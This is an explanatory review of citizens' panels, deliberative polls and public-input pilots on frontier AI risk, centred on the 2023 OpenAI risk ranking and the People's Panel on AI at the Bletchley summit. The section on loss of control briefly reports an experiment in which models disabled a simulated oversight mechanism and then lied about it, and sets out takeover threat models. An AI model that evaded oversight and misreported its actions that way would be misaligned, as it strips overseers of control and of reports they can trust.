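# What citizens' panels and deliberative polls concluded about frontier AI risks

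## How the public is asked about AI, and what counts as a frontier risk

Since 2023, AI companies, universities and charities have asked members of the public to learn about advanced artificial intelligence and say what should happen with it. Some organisers asked about AI as a whole, and others about a single product such as a chatbot. Formats included a dozen people meeting in person for a week and a thousand people voting online. The results bear on a current dispute over priorities. Many AI researchers think the most powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, but it is unclear how far the public shares that worry, or would share it after hearing the evidence.

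### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that was at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there now. General-purpose systems can write, code, analyse images and do many other tasks, unlike narrow systems, which do little besides a task such as playing chess or ranking search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. This review of the science grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

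Lawmakers need a more precise definition of frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From 2027, a state agency must advise every year on whether the definition still fits.

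A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The California law sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

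Biological weapons are one example of a frontier risk. An untrained person who wants to release a dangerous pathogen needs to know which organism to use and how to handle it in a laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can now provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices build such a weapon. Nobody has a good measure of how much physical obstacles, as opposed to a lack of knowledge, still hold novices back.

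Loss of control is harder to imagine and more disputed. It means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computing or a power grid. Laboratory experiments have shown parts of the first two conditions. In one, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities the full scenario requires. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while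 others think the whole scenario is implausible.

Both dangers differ from the harms that AI already does to identifiable people, such as when a recruitment program marks down applicants from one ethnic group or a chatbot replaces a freelance translator. Researchers can count such cases. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on total employment, and others that found shrinking demand for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier.

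The two groups overlap. In an annex to a policy brief from the time of the Bletchley summit, Alex Read of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democratic institutions abroad, lists the catastrophic risks recognised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They include rogue AI systems and AI-made bioweapons, but also persuasive propaganda and a corporate rush to replace human jobs. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the active loss of control described above from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens. So a member of the public who says "we are becoming too dependent on these things" may mean that school pupils are getting worse at arithmetic or that humans are slowly ceasing to govern themselves. Only the latter is a catastrophic risk on the definition used above, and it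 is seldom clear from a one-line survey statement which the speaker meant.

Critics also dispute whether catastrophic AI risk deserves public attention at all. Read reports that the Distributed AI Research Institute, among others, thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from exploitative labour practices and other present harms. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in 2023 put the chance of something going wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Organisers who leave catastrophe off the programme, or put it first, take a position in this dispute, even if they don't intend to.

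### Three ways of asking

In an ordinary opinion poll, people answer a fixed list of questions once, alone and without preparation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the results as "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". This criticism applies especially to frontier AI, because few respondents have had any reason to form a view on it. Organisers have tried three ways to address this problem.

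**Citizens' panels and assemblies.** A citizens' panel or assembly is a group that hears evidence, deliberates and writes recommendations. Organisers choose its members by lottery, a method called sortition, so that together they resemble the population. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a study for the OECD, Česnulaitytė describes the usual procedure. Organisers post invitations to a random part of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters, then draw members by lot from those who accept, balancing the draw by demographic characteristics. This can correct for age or gender, but people who agree to several weekends of policy discussion may still be unusually interested in policy.

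Members first learn about the issue from experts, interest groups and people it affects, and can often ask for further witnesses. They then weigh options with trained facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. In assemblies, members who are outvoted often get a minority report. The greatest difference from a poll is that participants write the answers themselves, so an idea that no organiser thought of can become a recommendation.

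The names of these processes don't reliably indicate their size or length. Česnulaitytė classes five processes that called themselves assemblies as panels, because they were shorter and smaller than the classic assemblies in Canada and Ireland. The *People's Panel on AI* (2023), which the British campaign group Connected by Data ran during the week of the Bletchley summit, was smaller still. The plan was for the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit specialising in selection by lottery, to choose 12 people at random.

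**Deliberative polls.** The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. A representative random sample first answers a questionnaire. Its members then read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree, before answering the same questionnaire again. The poll produces before-and-after ratings for every question, but no joint text. The shifts can be large. In a 2011 South Korean deliberative poll on unification, support for the country having its own nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent.

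The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, treats such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. This slightly overstates what the changes show, because opinions can also shift with the week's news, or because people think harder about a question the second time they are asked. To separate these effects from those of deliberation, organisers can survey a control group, who answer both questionnaires but do not deliberate, and subtract its change from that of the participants (a method called difference-in-differences). Even then, the result only shows what people came to think after these particular materials and these experts. As in a poll, participants can reject a proposal on the questionnaire but cannot add one, which matters a good deal for AI.

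In **public-input pilots**, an AI developer collects the public's views on risks or on how its models should behave, usually online and as a trial. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. A survey company provided a sample of 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules for a chatbot and could then add rules for others to vote on. They received a page of instructions and a set of frequently asked questions, but the organisers did not try to teach them the subject from scratch. The organisers admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced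 more junk submissions. The sample therefore leans towards people with some prior interest.

Other pilots give participants different tasks. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), made for OpenAI, participants saw two statements at a time and picked the more important one, and software turned the choices into a ranking. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. Of the three remedies, the pilot is closest to an ordinary poll, because people still answer alone and with almost no preparation. It differs in that some pilots let participants add items to the list, and the company asking has the power to act on the answers.

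The forms take very different amounts of each person's time. The table's figures for assemblies, panels and deliberative polls are averages that Česnulaitytė calculated from processes up to 2020, all commissioned by public authorities. Exercises on AI often differ from these averages.

| Form | Participants | Time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days, spread over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
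| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 days, spread over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Ratings before and after |
| Public-input pilot (Anthropic's) | 1,002 | About 34 votes each, online | Statements ordered by agreement |

In-depth deliberation limits how many people can take part. Suppose one person in twenty worries seriously about AI catastrophe. The chance that a random draw of 12 people includes none of them is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54 per cent. In a draw of 226, it is practically zero. A small panel can thus miss a minority concern through random selection alone. The thousand voters in a pilot will include many people with this worry, but they can't explain it to the others.

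### Three questions for every case

Because the exercises differ so much, a bare list of their conclusions is a poor guide to what the public thinks about catastrophe. Three questions make the cases comparable:

1. Was catastrophic risk on the agenda?
2. Did participants raise it themselves?
3. Did it reach the conclusions?

The agenda consists of the questions, proposals and materials that organisers put before participants. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, call the core of it the remit, the prompt that sets the bounds of the decision. They rank democratic processes by how much power an authority hands over, and at the lowest level that involves the public at all, the authority picks the remit and interprets the results as it wishes. Two teams at Meta helped the Stanford researchers choose the topics for the deliberative poll on chatbots that the company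 commissioned in 2023, according to Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed the event. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies whom the publication interviewed, sees the same problem in government exercises, where "a ceiling has been set" before organisers select any participants.

Organisers have decent reasons to limit what participants can discuss. The Collective Intelligence Project tied its exercise to tests that developers could run on their models, because it held that public input should feed into decisions someone is about to make. A group that may discuss anything can easily produce advice that nobody can use. But with such limits, the conclusions reflect the organisers' choice of subject as well as the participants' views.

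Organisers can also put a subject on the agenda without explaining it. Anthropic's pilot opened with 21 seed statements, which the organisers supplied for participants to vote on. Huang and colleagues tagged three of them as related to existential risk, including one that the AI should not act in a way that might threaten humanity. It is hard to see why participants would disagree with that statement, and the instructions did not explain how an AI system might threaten anyone. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of concern, and it does not count as participants raising the subject themselves.

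The topic a panel starts with also influences its members, even when no topic is off limits. In the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, the organisers of the People's Panel recall that they began with the AI already around the members, such as phones, smart speakers, social media and job application portals. This is a sensible way to teach, but it gives newcomers several hours of practice in thinking about present-day AI before frontier AI comes up.

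It can be hard to find out afterwards what participants raised, because organisers edit the record. Moderators at the Collective Intelligence Project removed statements they could not act on, including a plea that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", which never went to a vote. The participant who wrote it may have been thinking of catastrophe, jobs or religion. Transcripts and free-text answers are therefore better evidence of what participants raised than final reports are.

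A panel's conclusions depend heavily on its agenda. In an invented example, a health authority chooses 40 residents by lottery and asks them, over two weekends, "What rules should apply to the AI assistant that books appointments at local surgeries?" On the first morning a retired nurse says she is most frightened of somebody using AI to design a virus, and several people nod. The facilitator writes this on a sheet headed "other issues" and brings the group back to appointments. The final report makes ten recommendations, on privacy, accents the assistant fails to understand, and the right to reach a human being, but doesn't mention pandemics. A newspaper runs the headline "Public unworried by AI doom", although the panel was asked only about booking appointments.

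If anyone had asked the 40 residents to name their greatest fear about AI, 30 of them might have said an engineered pandemic, or none might have, not even the nurse. The report would contain the same ten recommendations in either case, so it gives no evidence about which is true. The omission of pandemics would be informative if the authority had asked "What about AI most needs government action?" and had briefed the residents fairly on biological risk, because they would then have had the chance to put pandemics on the list and preferred other things.

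## The risk ranking that 1,000 Americans made for OpenAI in 2023

Over two weeks in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public, and ranked their answers for OpenAI. The exercise dealt with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The participants matched the national census on gender, age, income and region. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a roundtable with some of the participants and would consider and respond to the findings, but it did not commit to acting on them. The organisers went further than this when they told prospective participants that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs.

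In *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems*, a talk recorded for OpenAI in July 2023, the organisation's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, explained why they had tied the exercise to evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). Most decisions about a model depend on first measuring what it does. Tests also conflict with each other less than rules do, because a company can add one for each group's concern without getting everybody to agree. Since few people could say which tests to build, the organisers asked about risks and planned to turn the answers into tests themselves.

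### How the ranking worked

Participants voted on ways to complete a sentence about AI safety for the public that broke off after "I want to make sure…". The organisers wrote 92 seed statements. Some named a type of harm, some concerned the people affected, and others dealt with who should measure the risks and how often. One was "The language model does not pretend to be human", which a researcher could turn into a test fairly directly.

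The voting took place on All Our Ideas, a free website for wiki surveys, which respondents help write as they answer. Voters choose between pairs of statements and can also submit their own, which later voters see once a moderator approves them. In this exercise, 44 submitted statements were approved, bringing the total to 136.

Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, the paper that proposed the method, give the formula that the website used to score a statement:

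score = 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)

The extra win and loss give a new statement a score of 50 and stop the first few votes from pushing it to either extreme. For example, a statement with 200 wins and 98 losses scores 100 × 201 ÷ 300, or 67, and one with 104 wins and 194 losses scores 35. These vote counts are invented, but both scores occurred in the OpenAI exercise. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the result the priority score and says only that it is based on the ratio of wins to losses, which is consistent with the formula.

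The score estimates how likely a statement is to beat another one picked at random, so it measures priority rather than agreement. Suppose there are only two statements, one about preventing an AI-made pandemic and one about preventing misinformation. If every voter fears the pandemic but finds misinformation slightly more pressing, the pandemic statement loses every vote and scores close to 0. Forcing a choice stops voters from rating everything as very important, as they easily can on an ordinary questionnaire.

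Salganik and Levy point out two faults in the simple formula. It counts a win over a popular statement the same as a win over an unpopular one, and someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. In the two wiki surveys they studied, for New York City and the OECD, some people voted far more than others. If the same happened in the AI exercise, the votes may not reflect the views of the American public, even though the participants resembled it. These faults probably have a modest effect on the scores, since in both surveys the simple scores correlated at about 0.95 with those from a slower statistical model that corrects both faults.

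It is also unclear whether the ranking includes votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said in its reply that it sent the poll to a subset of them, but the organisers' account of their method describes only the sample of 1,000. In the July talk for OpenAI, Huang had warned that asking only users might turn up "the most enthusiastic people in the room".

The thousand participants voted alone, without deliberating. Only six of them took part in a discussion, at the roundtable with OpenAI, and those six had volunteered rather than being chosen by lottery. The organisers contacted the first few participants who said they wanted to attend and why, talked to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, and recruited six. The roundtable is therefore evidence of what some keen participants meant, but not of how common their views were.

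### What came first and last

The report gives scores for the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked statements. The statements are shortened here, except for the one in quotation marks.

| Score | What the voter wants to make sure of |
|---|---|
| 67 | People fully understand the systems, since relying too much on something poorly understood is a huge concern |
| 66 | There is enough regulation for AI to benefit society |
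| 64 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers |
| 64 | AI helps people and does not hurt them |
| 63 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent |
| 37 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners |
| 37 | The model just repeats what its user will agree with |
| 35 | "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" |
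| 33 | AI models can speak as freely as people |
| 20 | Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI runs wild |

One of the statements that scored 37 seems to be missing a "not". Agreeing with it as printed means wanting a model that flatters its user, so a low score is to be expected.

Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. If their statements had been no more popular than the organisers', the chance of that would have been about 0.3 per cent. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, which hosts All Our Ideas, concludes that the public "did not simply validate an expert agenda; it expanded it". The participants' wording was new, but regulation, misinformation and misuse were already familiar subjects, and none of the five statements describes a danger that specialists had overlooked.

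Respondents' own ideas also took most of the top places in New York and at the OECD. Salganik and Levy attribute this to respondents writing far more ideas than the organisers did, and to the wide range in how popular those ideas were. The number of ideas can't explain the AI result, because the organisers wrote twice as many statements as the participants. A likelier reason is that the organisers wrote statements with tests in mind, while participants wrote broad wishes. "That it is used to help (not hurt) people" covers nearly every narrower aim in the pool, so a voter who cares about one of those aims gives up little by choosing it.

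The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. They classed four as ways of dealing with risk (labelled "safeguard" in the table below) and the other eleven as types of risk.

| Place | Category | Statements | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Safeguard |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Safeguard |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Safeguard |
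| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Risk |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Risk |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Risk |
| 7 | Ecosystem (monopolies, arms races) | 6 | Risk |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Risk |
| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Risk |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Risk |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Risk |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Risk |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Risk |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | Risk |
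| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Safeguard |

The counts add up to 166, 30 more than the number of statements, so the organisers presumably put some statements in more than one category.

The report's clearest finding is that participants wanted regulation. Of the 136 statements, one in favour of enough regulation ranked second, and the one about letting AI run wild ranked last by 13 points. Non-interference, which covered complaints about heavy-handed rules, was by far the lowest of the 15 categories.

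The Collective Intelligence Project also concluded that people were more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk. The evidence for this is weaker, because the prompt "I want to make sure…" favours safeguards. People asked to finish that sentence will tend to name something that should happen, such as proper regulation, even if what worries them is one particular danger. Someone who fears rogue AI and someone who has lost a job to a chatbot could both vote for more oversight, and both votes would count towards governance rather than the specific risk that worried each person.

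The finding on overreliance has a different problem, which is that it rests largely on a winning statement that combines two points, that people should understand AI systems and that depending on systems they don't understand is dangerous. Voters could not vote on these separately. Statements about understanding ranked second as a group, but cognitive impact, which covers effects on critical thinking and which the organisers linked to tests of overreliance, ranked twelfth. The votes are therefore stronger evidence that people want to understand AI systems than that they fear depending on them. Most of the detail about dependence comes from the roundtable, where one woman compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to find their own way, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap".

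### The evidence on catastrophe

The ranking covered catastrophic risk under "advanced AI", a category of ten statements on subjects such as AI agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts. The category came sixth overall and third among the eleven types of risk, behind misuse and performance but ahead of the categories covering jobs and inequality, unequal treatment of different groups, and privacy and child safety. That is fairly high for a ranking by people who had received no briefing, and it doesn't fit the idea that the public regards AI takeover as science fiction.

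AI takeover was not a leading concern either. None of the ten statements with printed scores mentions AI taking over or developing survival instincts, so every statement that does must have scored between 37 and 63, and none can have won much more than three in five of its contests. The category average also depends on how the statements were worded and which statements they were compared with. The same people would probably have voted differently on a sober sentence about human control than on a lurid one about machines with a will to live.

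The strongest sign that voters rejected alarm is the low score of the statement about nuclear weapons. It scored 35, third from the bottom, and lost about two contests in three. Voters were choosing between priorities rather than saying yes or no to each, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of Americans oppose strict controls on AI. The statement also combines a diagnosis (AI models are dangerous) with a drastic remedy, and someone who accepted the first might well reject the second. It doesn't complete the sentence grammatically, but that probably mattered little, since the second-placed statement was even more garbled. The 31-point gap between "sufficient regulations" and regulation fit for nuclear weapons suggests that participants wanted firm but ordinary rules, though a single statement can't establish much more than that.

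The categories also spread catastrophic risks across the ranking. The organisers grouped biological weapons under misuse with scams, hacking, surveillance, censorship and misinformation. Misuse was the highest type of risk, but the high-ranking examples that the report quotes concern misinformation, hate speech, violence and "subversive purposes". The category's rank doesn't show whether biological weapons raised or lowered its average. Oversight, the top category, covers how well people can monitor and control AI systems and how much those systems act without human input. Some people may have voted for it because they feared losing control of AI, and others because they wanted someone to check a chatbot's answers.

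Moderation entirely removed the view that AI development should stop. Before voting began, the organisers decided to exclude statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive, irrelevant or impossible for them to act on. Screening is normal in a wiki survey, and New York's officials let through only 244 of the 464 ideas that residents sent in, rejecting those they thought inappropriate or repetitive. The rule about action goes further, because it excludes statements for what their writers want. It excluded the plea against "dabbling in AI", which made sense for an exercise meant to produce tests, since no test of a model could satisfy someone who wants no models. But it also meant that the vote could not measure how many participants would rather stop, though an outright ban might have finished near the bottom, given how the nuclear statement fared.

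One roundtable participant, raising something close to loss of control, expected AI models to become better than people at every decision. The participant feared that governments and others would come to rely on them, which "will make us lose control over our life", adding, "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot." This is the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe. Nothing in the quotation suggests mass death or an AI system escaping its owners, and the speaker may have been thinking of benefits offices and banks rather than the fate of humanity. The organisers treated the comment as an example of institutional overreliance.

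### The recommendations and OpenAI's reply

The Collective Intelligence Project drew six recommendations from the votes and the roundtable:

1. Monitor the effects of AI systems after release.
2. Develop evaluations for overreliance.
3. Show that companies enforce their own rules on acceptable use.
4. Share data on how people use the systems.
5. Invest in public understanding and clear communication.
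6. Create forums for public input and give them influence over real decisions.

The recommendation on monitoring has good support in the votes. Two statements with almost the same wording ranked 22nd and 33rd of 136. The recommendation on enforcement addressed the worry about misuse. OpenAI's policies barred the use of its models for high-risk government decisions, including in criminal justice, but judges in Pakistan, Colombia, Britain and elsewhere had used ChatGPT when writing rulings. The case for clear communication came partly from a roundtable member who had only just learnt that he could not teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it.

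None of the six recommendations is about advanced AI. In an appendix, the organisers suggest tests for models that seek power or show other "existentially risky behavior", but they did not make this a recommendation. They did make one about overreliance, although cognitive impact ranked six places below advanced AI. They had a winning statement that used the word "reliance", and they may have left catastrophe to others because they meant their advice to complement existing efforts such as the declaration signed at the Bletchley summit. The table of categories is a better guide to participants' interest in AI takeover than the final list. The proposed tests of overreliance would measure things like how readily users accept false answers from a model. They would not measure whether a society has stopped making its own decisions, which is what the roundtable member feared.

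OpenAI replied in two paragraphs at the end of the report. The company agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation", and said it had already discussed the risk in the safety document for GPT-4, its leading model at the time. It said it was dedicated to studying the effects of its systems after release and sharing what it learnt with the public, the industry and governments. It also pointed to other ways for outsiders to contribute, including grants to ten teams for experiments in democratic input. It committed to research and partnerships "aligned with" the recommendations as a whole, but it named no new test, set no date, and did not say how it would show that it enforced its usage rules.

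The exercise had seemed to offer more than that. In September, Andresen (2023) had written in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, that the ranking would inform model evaluations, the criteria for releasing models, standards and regulation. Lama Ahmad, who led public-input projects at OpenAI, had been more cautious in the July talk. She said that the company wanted to act slowly because changes to a model affect many people, and accepted that the process could lose some legitimacy as a result.

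The organisers later described the outcome modestly. In *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), the Collective Intelligence Project gives the product of its work with OpenAI as a "usable, ranked list of risks", while its project with Anthropic produced a model trained on rules that the public had helped to write. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), which draws on conversations with some of the teams that received OpenAI's grants, reports that the company did not try to steer their work, but that many of them thought it was not very interested in the results.

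## The People's Panel on AI during the Bletchley summit

The Americans who ranked risks for OpenAI voted alone. In the autumn of the same year, 11 people from across England spent four days in London discussing AI with experts and each other, during the week that ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, the campaign group that organised this People's Panel on AI, asked the panel to review the summit and the public talks around it, and to make recommendations. The material they reviewed therefore included catastrophic risk, although nobody set them a question about it.

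### What the summit put first

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government said the summit would focus on misuse of frontier AI, such as for a biological attack or cyberattack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, did not think anyone needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet. He defended the focus on them by arguing that the consequences "would be incredibly serious", as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

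The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint statement on the summit's first day, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content. They promised to study the risks together and develop policies for them, but did not commit to any particular rule.

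According to the chairs' notes from that day's roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on misuse thought that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The group on loss of control was less worried about existing systems, which needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. It expected future models to improve on all these points and could not rule out that they would threaten human existence. It mentioned a pause in some parts of frontier development as one response.

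The summit also covered present harms. Participants in a roundtable led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University discussed threats to democracy, human rights and equality, and wanted governments to include a wide range of citizens in bodies such as advisory boards. But the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that summit participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing" dangers.

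Many campaigners thought this was the wrong emphasis. Before the summit, more than 100 organisations complained in an open letter to Sunak that it was a "closed-door event" focused too much on remote existential risks when algorithms were already getting people fired or unfairly profiling them for loans. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights.

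The AI Fringe, a series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, was a friendlier response to the same gap. The advisory firm Milltown Partners organised it to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety and bring in groups that seldom took part. The summit was closed to the public, so most of what the panel heard in person came from the Fringe.

### Who the members were

The organisers described the panel as randomly selected, but the selection was random only among people who had volunteered. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, by Tim Davies, research and practice director of Connected by Data, the Sortition Foundation sent information to an opt-in list of potential participants, over 490 people expressed an interest, and the foundation drew 12 of them at random. Unlike the random mailing that citizens' assemblies usually begin with, this method could not reach people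 who would never join such a list.

The foundation balanced the draw by experience of AI to avoid a panel of technology enthusiasts. The range ran from people who felt able to explain how AI works to people who had never thought about it. The foundation also balanced the draw by age, gender, ethnicity, region and local deprivation. The members were between 22 and 70 and included carers, civil servants and retired engineers. Twelve joined a two-hour introductory video call the week before the summit, and 11 of them took part in London.

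On that call, members were hopeful about healthcare and worried about social media, manipulated information, jobs and growing reliance on AI. They also asked how safe AI was and whether it could "get into the wrong hands". That question was the closest they came to raising the misuse of frontier AI before the topic came up at the summit, though whoever asked it may have been thinking of fraudsters rather than terrorists. Some members also seem to have arrived with a fear of losing control of AI, as Connected by Data (2024) mentioned "uninformed" fears about "robots taking over" when looking back on the project.

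### Four days in London

The panel met from Tuesday to Friday, facilitated by Hopkins Van Mil, a public deliberation company. Members first discussed the AI already in their lives, before going to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, and a discussion about the need for the current debate on AI safety. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023), Davies argues that talking about rules for familiar technology can guide the regulation of frontier systems. Members asked, for example, whether the default settings for smart-speaker recordings should change. Such discussions are a good guide to questions about data and consent, but less useful for regulating a model that can help design a virus.

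On Wednesday, members tried out ChatGPT and then went to the Hopes and Fears Lab, where scientists talk to visitors one to one. According to the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP), which runs the lab, the subjects included health, work, creativity and truth. One visitor's conversation about truth ran through the 15-minute timer twice. At a Fringe session on public voice, panel members asked whether the debate should start from what is good for society rather than from technology. That evening they drew up their own starting questions, such as "How do we want to work?" and "How do we want to travel?"

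On Thursday members watched recordings of the closing plenary from the summit's first day, in which the working groups reported their conclusions. They questioned four experts, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the research programme Responsible AI UK and the Institute for the Future of Work, about who should govern AI. They also heard Schaake, who had come from Bletchley to speak at the Fringe. The bulletins describe no session on biological weapons or on AI systems that escape control, so members probably learnt about these dangers mainly from the plenary, news of the declaration and other speakers' remarks.

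The last exercise before drafting was a "postcard from the future" about what the world might look like in 2028 if AI is going well. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) lists nine answers, including individualised learning, cancer research, higher crop yields, affordable housing and less screen time. The answers are benefits because the exercise was about a good future. The organisers don't mention a similar exercise about a 2028 in which AI had gone badly, which would have been a simple way to find out what members feared most.

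### The seven recommendations

Members spent Friday morning on their recommendations and presented them at 13:30 to an audience from industry, government, universities and civil society. Davies published all seven in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. In shortened form, the panel called for:

1. A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, and including the global south.
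2. A British system of governance with citizens at its heart. Roundtables of researchers, ethicists, companies and others would supply evidence, and the government and citizens would work with them on decisions.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training for everyone who needs it, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into.
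5. A continued national conversation, including a continued role for the panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

Much of the list is about who should take part in decisions rather than what they should decide. The organisers had encouraged this focus. Their article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation lists the panel's four tasks as summarising what it had learnt, assessing this against members' hopes and expectations, imagining how people might be involved in decisions about AI, and making recommendations. The second and fifth recommendations largely answer the third task. Members had also attended a Fringe session in favour of public engagement, and Schaake had passed on calls at the summit for randomly chosen citizens to join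 AI advisory bodies. The panel may well have reached the same view without these influences, but the recommendations can't show that it would have.

The facilitators' report on the discussions adds a set of red lines, which Davies summarises in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. AI should not:

- increase inequality or division in society;
- profile people in ways that undermine equality;
- abuse personal data;
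- replace human contact where that is best for society, or take over critical roles such as judge or juror.

None of the red lines concerns weapons or systems that evade control. But the last one overlaps with the summit's discussion of loss of control, where the roundtable agreed that there are "decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". Panel members seem to have arrived at this red line by thinking about courts and care rather than human survival. A rule that keeps people in charge of important decisions would address both concerns.

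### What the panel thought of the summit

Also on Friday morning, members discussed how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public's concerns. They were glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections, the creative industries, the need for regulation and the politics of AI, including the fact that not everybody thinks AI is a good idea. They also welcomed the declaration's recognition of AI safety and the comparisons with safety systems for nuclear power and airlines. The declaration makes neither comparison, so members probably heard them in the plenary or from speakers at the Fringe.

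They wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists, the current harms of AI (particularly through social media), the role of citizens, and "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

The panel's requests about power, current harms and citizens could have come from the open letter, but its request about weapons could not. The signatories thought the summit spent too much time on speculative dangers, whereas the panel thought it had not made enough progress on one of them. This disagreement is the best evidence that members formed their own view of the summit and did not simply absorb that of their organisers, who, to their credit, published the panel's view.

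The phrase could refer to weapons that somebody builds with the help of AI or to AI itself as a weapon, and "practical" suggests that members had heard plenty about the danger but little about what anyone would do about it. On either reading, the concern is misuse. The review does not mention loss of control, the other half of the summit's agenda, even though some members had arrived afraid of robots taking over. It is also unclear how many of the 11 members shared the concern about weapons, since the bulletins give no votes and *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2024), a joint report by organisations involved in the Fringe, notes that members did not agree on every point.

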